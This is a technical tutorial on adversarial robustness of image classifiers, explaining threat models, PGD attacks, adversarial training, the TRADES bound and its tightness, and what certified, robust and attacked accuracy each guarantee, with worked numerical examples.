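# Do the provable bounds for TRADES hold in practice, and how tight are robustness certificates?

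## Adversarial examples, robust error and how attacks estimate it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. TRADES, a method from 2019, trains classifiers to withstand such inputs by minimising a loss derived from a proved upper bound on the error an attacker can cause. Whether the proof helps a real network depends on how one defines the attacker and measures the error, and the usual measurements give only a lower bound on that error.

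The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They used numerical optimisation to find the smallest change to an image that would make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, give it a wrong label of their choosing. AlexNet classified a whole set of altered photographs as "ostrich", though it had recognised the originals correctly. Battista Biggio and other security researchers had independently found the same weakness in support vector machines and neural networks, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified defences by Brau, Piras and colleagues.

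Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tried both on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

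*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples using only a linear model. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n. The change in score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. On a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, this attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

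### The threat model and the radius

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without one, no experiment could properly refute the claim. The usual threat model in this field is an attacker who wants any wrong label, has full knowledge of the network (the "white-box" setting), and may change the input by at most a perturbation radius ε in some norm.

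The two most common measures of the size of a change are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can change every pixel by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

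For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the standard radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, fixed both for its public leaderboard. The ℓ∞ radius is eight of the 255 steps of brightness, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For MNIST the customary ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, nearly a third of the way from black to white. People can still read the digits at that radius because the originals are almost pure black and white. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), notes that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. The standard radii have hardly changed since then, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still reports results at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

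Robustness at one of these radii does not guarantee robustness at the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 can also change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

Real attackers need not keep their changes small in either norm. They can rotate an image or cover part of it, for instance. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited, but defend them as precise and argue that a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They add that an attack from outside the stated threat model may be informative but does not break the defence, since nobody claimed protection against it.

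### Natural error and robust error

With the attacker fixed, one can define the damage. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, work with two classes. The label Y is +1 or −1, the network computes a score f(X) for an input X, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The product f(X)·Y, known as the margin, is therefore positive when the prediction is right. The natural error is the probability of a mistake on an unmodified input:

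R_nat(f) = Pr( f(X)·Y ≤ 0 )

The robust error is the probability that a mistake exists somewhere within reach:

R_rob(f) = Pr( there is an X′ with ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε and f(X′)·Y ≤ 0 )

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error is never smaller than natural error, because the allowed perturbations include leaving X unchanged. The difference between them is the boundary error, R_bdy, which is the probability that the classifier gets X right but X lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the score is zero. So R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy exactly.

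Natural and robust error can differ by as much as 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "+1" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because moving a point never changes its answer. It therefore has the lower robust error, even though it ignores its input.

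### A smoother stand-in for the count of mistakes

Both errors are averages of a zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A small change to a network's weights usually leaves this average unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimising it directly is computationally intractable for many families of classifiers. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a function φ of the margin α that is easier to minimise. Two common surrogates are the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + e^(−α)).

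| Margin α | Zero-one count | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The hinge loss and the base-2 logistic loss are never smaller than the classification error, which counts 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. If the average hinge loss over some images is 0.1, the classifier gets at most 10% of them wrong. However, a low error does not imply a low surrogate loss. A classifier that gets every image right with a margin of 0.1 has an error of zero but an average hinge loss of 0.9, so the surrogate bound on its error is 90%, which is correct but nearly useless. The bound also depends on how the loss is scaled. Deep-learning software normally computes the logistic loss with a natural logarithm instead of log₂, which lowers the loss at margin zero to 0.69. The loss can then be less than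 1 for narrow mistakes, so its average is no longer guaranteed to bound the error.

A surrogate loss worth minimising must do more than upper-bound the number of errors. Bartlett and colleagues also require it to be classification-calibrated, which means that whenever one label is more likely than the other, a prediction with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher average loss than the lowest achievable. Hinge and logistic loss both meet this condition.

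### Projected gradient descent

An attacker wants to find the worst point within the radius. For a linear classifier, the sign-of-the-weights shift described above gives that point exactly. No such formula exists for a deep network, so the standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative search that Mądry and colleagues made the field's default. Despite the name, the attacker uses gradient ascent, since the aim is to make the loss L as large as possible. In ℓ∞, the search works as follows.

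1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
3. Project: if any pixel has ended up more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest permitted value. Then return to step 2.

Each round replaces x′ with Π( x′ + α·sign(∇L(x′)) ), where Π is the projection. Suppose a CIFAR-10 pixel has brightness 120 out of 255 and the radius is 8, so the pixel can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient stays positive, a step of 2 takes it to 127, and the next takes it to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps when training on CIFAR-10, and forty steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and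 colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image, with no random start.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

When PGD finds an adversarial example for a test image, this proves that the network is not robust on that image, and anyone can check the result. If the search fails, either no adversarial example exists within the radius or PGD missed one, and we can't tell which from the attack alone. Attacked accuracy, the share of test images the network still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for that test set.

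Mądry and colleagues' results show that stronger attacks lower the upper bound on the same network's robust accuracy. One MNIST network, trained to resist attacks at ε = 0.3, kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for whether an attack is too weak to evaluate a defence. The test keeps all of a defended network's layers except the last, and trains a new last layer to separate points well inside the permitted ball from points on its surface. The surface points are then adversarial examples by construction, and a competent attack ought to find one. For eleven of thirteen published defences,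 the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. A frequent cause of failure is gradient masking, where the network's gradients are uninformative although adversarial examples exist.

Random testing can easily miss adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. Computing robust accuracy exactly is usually impractical too, since Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore use attacks to find an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the radius changes a given prediction, to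 find a lower bound.

Published leaderboards report upper bounds on robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for ε = 8/255. On average, they classify 87.49% of unmodified images correctly, and 53.44% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The most robust model scores 93.6% and 75.28%. Even for this model, at least 18% of all test images are classified correctly until they are attacked.

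### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacker's images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation δ of each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the attack always found the worst perturbation, and the loss were never less than the zero-one loss, the average loss would be an upper bound on robust error over the training images. Driving that average to zero would then guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds on those images.

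In practice, PGD does the inner search, and the perturbation it finds may not be the worst one. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, and adversarial training by itself guarantees nothing. The surrogate loss overestimates the error while the incomplete search underestimates the worst-case loss, so the training loss can be above or below the robust error. Suppose the worst point near an image has a hinge loss of 1.4, which means the network misclassifies it, but PGD finds only a point with a loss of 0.7, which the network classifies correctly. The training loss for that image is then 0.7, although the image counts as 1 in the robust error.

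Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. The conjecture makes PGD a sensible attack to train against. It is also a far better one than FGSM, because networks that they trained on FGSM images at large radii resisted FGSM but had no robustness against PGD. However, the clustering is no evidence about points that PGD cannot reach, so the highest loss it finds cannot replace the true maximum in a theorem.

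### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019, after their entry based on it won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew roughly 2,000 submissions. The first term of its loss penalises wrong answers on unmodified images, as ordinary training does. The second penalises disagreement between the network's output on an image and its output on the nearby image where the two differ most, whatever the true label is, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. TRADES weights the second term by β = 1/λ, and a larger β increases robustness but usually lowers natural accuracy somewhat. PGD again searches for the nearby image, starting from a tiny random offset because the disagreement and its gradient are both zero at the original image. The design follows from Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which bounds robust error from above by a natural-error term and a boundary-error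 term.

That bound may not hold for the networks people train, because the theorem uses an exact maximum and the full distribution of images, while in practice people approximate the maximum with PGD and have only a finite sample. Even if the bound holds, it may be far from the real error. For example, a bound of 100% on the robust error holds for every classifier.

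## Identify what kind of guarantee is claimed

Zhang and colleagues write that TRADES performs well "while providing theoretical guarantees". *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) later reports certified accuracy for a classifier built with TRADES. The two guarantees differ in kind and apply to different models. Researchers use "provable", "guaranteed" and "certified" for at least five kinds of statement, and evidence that refutes one kind may be irrelevant to another.

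### A bound on an average

Some theorems, including the TRADES theorem, relate a classifier's error to another quantity, with both averaged over a distribution of inputs. For two-class problems, the TRADES theorem limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. It holds for every probability distribution and, apart from mathematical oddities, every score function.

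Refuting such a theorem requires a distribution and a score function for which the error exceeds the bound. A single adversarial example is not enough. If the bound on robust error is 5%, an attacker may still succeed on about 500 of every 10,000 images, and the theorem gives no way to tell which ones.

### A certificate for one input

A deterministic certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes one model's prediction for one input. Linear classifiers are the simplest example because the distance to their decision boundary has an exact formula, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

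The score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 12 at the point (3, 2). The weights have an ℓ2 norm of 5, so the decision boundary is 12/5 = 2.4 away, and no perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 norm can change the prediction. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the radius falls from 2.4 to about 1.71. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule for other norms.

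One perturbation that lies within the radius and changes the prediction refutes a deterministic certificate.

### A certificate with a stated confidence

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and a larger majority gives a larger certified radius. A program can only estimate the majority from a finite sample, so it may overestimate it and certify too large a radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that their procedure makes this error with probability at most α for each image. They set α to 0.001 and used 100,000 noisy copies, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as standard practice. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same α with 10,000 copies.

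The 0.1% is the chance of drawing an unlucky sample of noise, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If a certificate is false, an adversarial example exists within the radius, and an attacker can keep looking for it. Finding one would not refute the guarantee, which allows for occasional false certificates, but a rate of false certificates well above 0.1% would.

The chances of error also add up across certificates. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a method in which the noise level varies with the input, so each image needs two certificates. If they can fail with probabilities α and β, both hold with probability at least 1 − α − β. By the same rule, 100 certificates with α = 0.001 are all true with probability at least 90%. Across CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates at that α is at most ten.

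### A result about minimising a loss

A consistency result guarantees that as a classifier's surrogate loss approaches the lowest achievable value, its error approaches the lowest achievable error. For natural error, this holds if the loss is classification-calibrated. A counterexample would be a sequence of classifiers whose loss approaches the minimum while their error does not. Because the guarantee concerns a limit, it gives no figure for a particular trained network's error, and a network with high error does not contradict it if the network's loss is still well above the minimum.

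### A guarantee with a condition

Many guarantees depend on an assumption about the model, the data or the attacker. Brau and colleagues give a certificate that depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the maximum factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. In ℓ2, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by L√2. With a gap of 1.4 and L = 1, the radius is 0.99. If L is really 2, the radius should be only 0.49, and an adversarial example may exist at a distance of 0.6. Such an example would make the certificate computed with L = 1 false, but it would not contradict the theorem, which requires the correct L.

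Other conditions concern the data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) derives certificates assuming that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. A camera that produces darker pictures after calibration would break that assumption.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that no norm-bounded attacker can push a model's accuracy below its certified accuracy. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays the same within ε of each input. Zhang and colleagues' toy problem violates these assumptions because its labels alternate in stripes of width ε.

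A refutation of a conditional guarantee needs a counterexample in which the condition holds. In practice, critics do better to test the condition.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the prediction cannot change. It is sound if it never certifies an input for which an adversarial example exists within the radius. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe a sound verifier as having no false positives and a complete one as having no false negatives. Smoothing is sound only up to its stated confidence.

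Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that returns "unknown" for every input is perfectly sound, and it certifies nothing.

Interval bound propagation is fast and sound but incomplete, so it can fail to certify a robust input. It bounds the values that each unit can take, layer by layer. Suppose an attacker can set an input x anywhere between 0 and 1. Two hidden units both equal x, and the score is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.5. The score is always 0.5, so the prediction never changes. But the method treats the two units as if they could vary independently, so it bounds their difference between −1 and 1 and the score between −0.5 and 1.5. Since that range includes negative scores, the method cannot certify the input.

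Complete verification avoids such failures, but every known method's running time can grow exponentially with network size. Li and colleagues found that the best complete verifiers could handle about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the network had been trained in a way that made it easier to verify. Without such training, the limit was about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers. Mangal and colleagues cite a competition in which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained network. If a complete verifier runs out of time on an image, the image counts as uncertified, just as it does when an incomplete verifier fails to certify it.

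### Certified, robust and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at radius ε. On a fixed test set, with a sound verifier:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

The first inequality holds because every correctly classified image with a certificate is robust. The second holds because no attack within the radius can succeed on a robust image. All three figures must refer to the same model, images, norm and radius. Consider ten images:

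| Images | Original prediction | Adversarial example within ε? | Attack succeeds? | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Correct | No | No | Yes |
| 5–6 | Correct | No | No | No |
| 7 | Correct | Yes | No | No |
| 8–9 | Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | Wrong | Already wrong | Not needed | Yes |

Natural accuracy is 90%. Attacked accuracy is 70%, because images 1 to 7 survive the attacks. Robust accuracy is 60%, because image 7 has an adversarial example that the attacks missed. Certified accuracy is 40%, not counting image 10, which has a certificate but a wrong prediction. A tester sees only the results of the attacks and the verifier, so they can conclude only that robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%. The uncertainty comes from images 5, 6 and 7, where both the attacks and the verifier failed. A stronger attack might find the adversarial example for image 7, and a tighter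 verifier might certify images 5 and 6.

These figures apply to only one test set. Mangal and colleagues note that standard statistical results, such as Hoeffding's inequality, extend certified accuracy to unseen inputs from the same distribution. For 10,000 independently drawn images not used in training or tuning, the inequality gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a measured certified accuracy of 60% implies at least 58.8% on the distribution. For ten images the margin is 39 points, so the 40% in the example would imply at least 1%.

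With smoothing, the first inequality could fail slightly because a few certificates may be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figure "approximate" certified accuracy, though they found the correction negligible for small α.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Position* with a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, so every input gets a certificate but accuracy is low. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes, such a classifier would have 10% natural accuracy and 10% certified accuracy at any radius. This is why certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which requires knowing the true labels.

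In actual use nobody knows the true label, and researchers disagree about what a certificate is worth in that case. Mangal and colleagues prove that an incoming image with a certificate at radius ε is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the image. The two groups make different assumptions about the attacker. Mangal and colleagues assume a change of at most ε, so the original image lies inside the certified region and must have received the same prediction. Without that limit, an attacker can move the image further, to a point where the wrong prediction is stable enough to be certified. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius. Even then, the model may have been wrong about the original image.

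Robustness and certifiability are also independent, as Brau and colleagues stress. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but if its inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the certificates will cover only tiny radii. A network may also be hard to fool even though no available method can prove it, and this can be true of networks trained with TRADES. Li and colleagues class TRADES as an empirical defence, meaning one that researchers judge by attacking it. They report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small networks trained with strong empirical defences, while most incomplete verifiers cannot. A robust network may therefore have low certified accuracy because the verifier is weak.

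### Questions to ask about TRADES

Four questions help identify what a claimed guarantee covers. The answers for the TRADES theorem differ sharply from those for the certified result of Blum and colleagues.

| Question | TRADES theorem | TRADES with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| For which inputs, norm and radius? | An average over a two-class distribution, for any norm and radius | Individual CIFAR-10 test images, at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 |
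| For the trained model or an idealised one? | Any score function, including a trained two-class network | The majority vote over noisy copies, not the network alone |
| Can every term be computed? | Not for a deep network on real images | Yes, by sampling, with a small chance of error |
| Which assumptions are untested? | None about the data; the conditions on the loss can be checked on paper | That the attacker stays within the radius and the code is correct |

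The TRADES theorem therefore bounds an average and does not certify any single image. Its weakness, shown in the third row, is that the bound contains the lowest loss any classifier could achieve, as well as the exact maximum and the full distribution, which people can only approximate. Zhang and colleagues leave the analysis of finite samples to future research. They also describe two steps between the theorem and the practical algorithm as "heuristics": extending the method to more than two classes, and approximately solving the min-max problem with alternating gradient steps. Their ten-class CIFAR-10 network depends on both.

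Blum and colleagues report certificates that hold with a stated confidence. They trained a new network with a TRADES loss on noisy images, then applied Cohen and colleagues' procedure. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 62.6% and a natural accuracy of 78.8%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues list this result and the attack results for the original network in separate tables in the public TRADES code repository, but both tables have a column headed "Robust Accuracy". The 62.6% is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy at radius 2/255, apart from a small chance of false certificates. The 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD is an upper bound for a different model, the original network, at a radius about four times as large. Neither figure is a value of the bound in the TRADES theorem.

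## Read the TRADES bound and what "tightest" means in it

The TRADES theorem gives an upper bound on the difference between the robust error of a two-class score function f and R\*_nat, the lowest achievable natural error. The bound is the sum of a natural term, which measures how well f fits unmodified inputs, and a boundary term, which measures how many inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues call it the "tightest possible upper bound uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". This is true in a specific sense, but the bound can still be ten times the robust error in a simple example.

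### The decomposition and the baseline

The derivation starts from the identity R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy. Subtracting R\*_nat from both sides gives

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat = ( R_nat(f) − R\*_nat ) + R_bdy(f)

In the toy problem with alternating stripes, the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label, has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1. The classifier that always outputs "+1" has a natural error of 0.5 and a boundary error of 0.

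The TRADES bound compares a classifier's robust error with the best natural error, R\*_nat. Zhang and colleagues explain why in slides for a December 2019 talk. They want a classifier f whose robust error is within δ of the best possible among classifiers with natural error of at most R\*_nat + δ. Showing that R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ δ is enough, because robust error is never below natural error, and natural error is never below R\*_nat.

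This sufficient condition can be impossible to meet. On the stripes, R\*_nat is 0 but every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.5, so the left-hand side and any correct upper bound on it are also at least 0.5.

### Calibration and the ψ-transform

Natural error is a zero-one count, so the next step is to bound R_nat(f) − R\*_nat using a surrogate loss φ. The tool comes from Bartlett and colleagues. Take a single input whose label is +1 with probability η. If the classifier gives it the score α, the average loss there is

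C_η(α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α)

Let H(η) be the lowest value of C_η over all scores, and let H⁻(η) be its lowest value over scores that are zero or have the sign of the less probable label. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 0.5.

Suppose η = 0.8 and φ is the hinge loss. The best score is 1, with an average loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The best nonpositive score is 0, with an average loss of 1. Getting the sign wrong therefore adds at least 0.6 to the average loss. It also adds 0.6 to the error, because the less likely label is wrong 80% of the time and the more likely one 20%. For any η above 0.5, the extra error is θ = 2η − 1.

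The smallest extra loss that can accompany an extra error of θ at one input is

ψ̃(θ) = H⁻( (1 + θ)/2 ) − H( (1 + θ)/2 )

The ψ-transform, ψ, is the largest convex function that never exceeds ψ̃. Convexity matters because the bound has to survive averaging over many inputs with different values of η. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. With R_φ(f) for the average of φ(f(X)·Y) and R\*_φ for its lowest achievable value, the result is

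ψ( R_nat(f) − R\*_nat ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R\*_φ

If φ is calibrated, ψ has an inverse, so the excess natural error is at most ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ). If φ is also convex, ψ simplifies to ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2), because zero then gives the lowest expected loss among scores without the right sign.

The last column of this table gives the resulting bound on excess natural error when the excess loss is 0.01.

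| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Bound at excess loss 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 0.010 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 0.010 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.141 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) | 0.118 |

For exponential and logistic loss, ψ(θ) grows like θ² near zero, so its inverse behaves like a square root. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.01 requires an excess loss of about 0.00005 with exponential loss, compared with 0.01 with hinge loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) cites a result by Frongillo and Waggoner that losses such as the logistic cannot, in general, give a better bound than a square root.

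### Theorem 3.1, inequality by inequality

Zhang and colleagues' upper bound, Theorem 3.1 of their paper, covers every non-negative calibrated loss φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, every measurable score function f, every distribution over inputs and two labels, and every λ > 0. Writing E for the average over the distribution, it has two lines:

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + R_bdy(f)

≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + E[ max over ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(X′)·f(X)/λ ) ]

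The first line combines the decomposition with Bartlett and colleagues' inequality and leaves the boundary error unchanged. The boundary error is also a zero-one count, so the second line replaces it, in four steps, with a quantity that has a useful gradient.

1. Boundary error covers only the inputs near the boundary that f gets right. Include the ones that f gets wrong as well, which can only raise the total.
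2. An input X is near the boundary when some permitted X′ has a score of the opposite sign, or zero. The product f(X′)·f(X) is then zero or negative. The true label has now disappeared from the term.
3. Divide the product by λ. Since λ is positive, the sign stays the same.
4. Replace the count with φ of the divided product. This is safe if φ is at least 1 wherever its argument is zero or negative.

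The first of these steps makes the bound count some inputs twice. An input that is both misclassified and near the boundary contributes to both the natural term and the boundary term, so the total can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate.

The last step needs the condition φ(0) ≥ 1. If φ(0) were 0.5, an input whose worst neighbour falls just across the boundary would add only about 0.5 to a term that should count it as 1. The natural term doesn't need the condition, because halving φ also halves ψ, and the inverse of ψ then cancels the halving.

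Strictly, φ(0) ≥ 1 is not enough, because the last step also needs φ to be at least 1 for negative arguments. This follows if φ never increases with the margin, but the theorem does not list that among its conditions. One of Bartlett and colleagues' example losses gives a counterexample. Divided by four, it equals 1 for all arguments up to zero, except for 0.75 at −1, and 0 for all positive arguments, except for 0.5 at 1. It is calibrated and has φ(0) = 1. On the stripes, let f be +2 or −2 with the correct sign everywhere, and set λ = 4. Every margin is 2, so the natural term is 0. The products in the boundary term, after division by λ, are 1 and −1, so that term is 0.75. The robust error is 1, so the theorem would require 1 ≤ 0.75.

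This is a gap in the wording more than a practical problem. None of the four losses in the table increases with the margin, so the theorem holds for all of them. Frank avoids the gap by assuming a non-increasing loss.

### A worked example on a line

Suppose the input is a single number. It is ±1 with probability 0.9 and ±0.1 with probability 0.1, with each sign equally likely. The label is the sign of the input, and the attacker can move the input by up to ε = 0.2.

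The score f(x) = x classifies every unmodified input correctly, so both its natural error and R\*_nat are 0. An attacker can move 0.1 to −0.1 and −0.1 to 0.1, but can't bring 1 below 0.8. The robust error is therefore 0.1, and a perfect bound would also be 0.1.

We can compute the bound with hinge loss, for which ψ⁻¹ is the identity. The inputs at ±1 have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0. Those at ±0.1 have a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.9. The average loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lowest achievable loss is 0, since the score 10x has a margin of at least 1 on every input. The natural term is therefore 0.09 − 0 = 0.09.

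We first compute the boundary term with λ = 0.8. From X = 1, the attacker's worst point is X′ = 0.8. The product of the scores is 0.8, which becomes 1 after dividing by λ, so the hinge loss is 0. From X = 0.1, the worst point is X′ = −0.1. The product is −0.01, which becomes −0.0125, so the hinge loss is 1.0125. The negative inputs give the same values by symmetry. The boundary term is therefore 0.1 × 1.0125 = 0.10125, and the whole bound is about 0.191.

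With λ = 8, the same score function gives a much looser bound. Dividing the product of 0.8 at X = 1 by λ gives 0.1, so the hinge loss there is 0.9, even though no permitted attack on that input succeeds. The boundary term rises to 0.910 and the bound to 1.000, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

| Score f(x) | λ | Natural term | Boundary term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
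| x | 8 | 0.09 | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| x | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.101 | 0.191 |
| x | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 10.1 | 10.19 |
| 10x | 80 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 1000x³ | 512,000 | 0 | 0.1000002 | 0.1000002 |

The scores in every row are positive for positive inputs and negative for negative ones, so they all give the same predictions and the same robust error, 0.1. The bound, however, ranges from almost exactly 0.1 to more than 10.

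The example also shows that the bound can fail without φ(0) ≥ 1. If we halve the hinge loss, so that φ(0) = 0.5, and take f(x) = 10x with λ = 80, the natural term is still 0 but the boundary term falls to 0.051. The supposed upper bound is then about half the true robust error.

### Why the scale of f and the choice of λ matter

Robust error depends only on the sign of f, so multiplying every score by a positive number c changes neither the predictions nor which attacks succeed. The surrogate loss, however, also depends on the size of the scores. In the example, the natural term is 0.09 when c = 1 and falls to zero when c reaches 10, because the smallest margin is then 1.

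The boundary term contains the product of two scores, which scales with c². Multiplying f by 10 has the same effect on the term as dividing λ by 100. To keep the boundary term at 0.101, λ has to rise from 0.8 to 80.

For a fixed f, the theorem holds for every positive λ, so we can use whichever value gives the smallest bound. If λ is too large, all the products shrink towards zero and even very safe inputs have a loss of nearly 1. Too small a λ gives the safe inputs zero loss, but raises the loss far above 1 for each input that an attacker can push across the boundary. For a score cx, the best choice is λ = 0.8c², and the boundary term never falls below 0.10125. The cubic score gets closer to 0.1 because its value at 1 is a thousand times its value at 0.1, so a very large λ can keep the loss at zero for the safe inputs and barely above 1 for the others.

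In training, by contrast, f is not fixed, and λ influences which classifier training produces. Zhang and colleagues' training objective adds the surrogate loss to the boundary term and leaves out ψ⁻¹. They note that, on the stripes, minimising this objective leads towards the Bayes classifier as λ grows and towards the always-"+1" classifier as λ shrinks.

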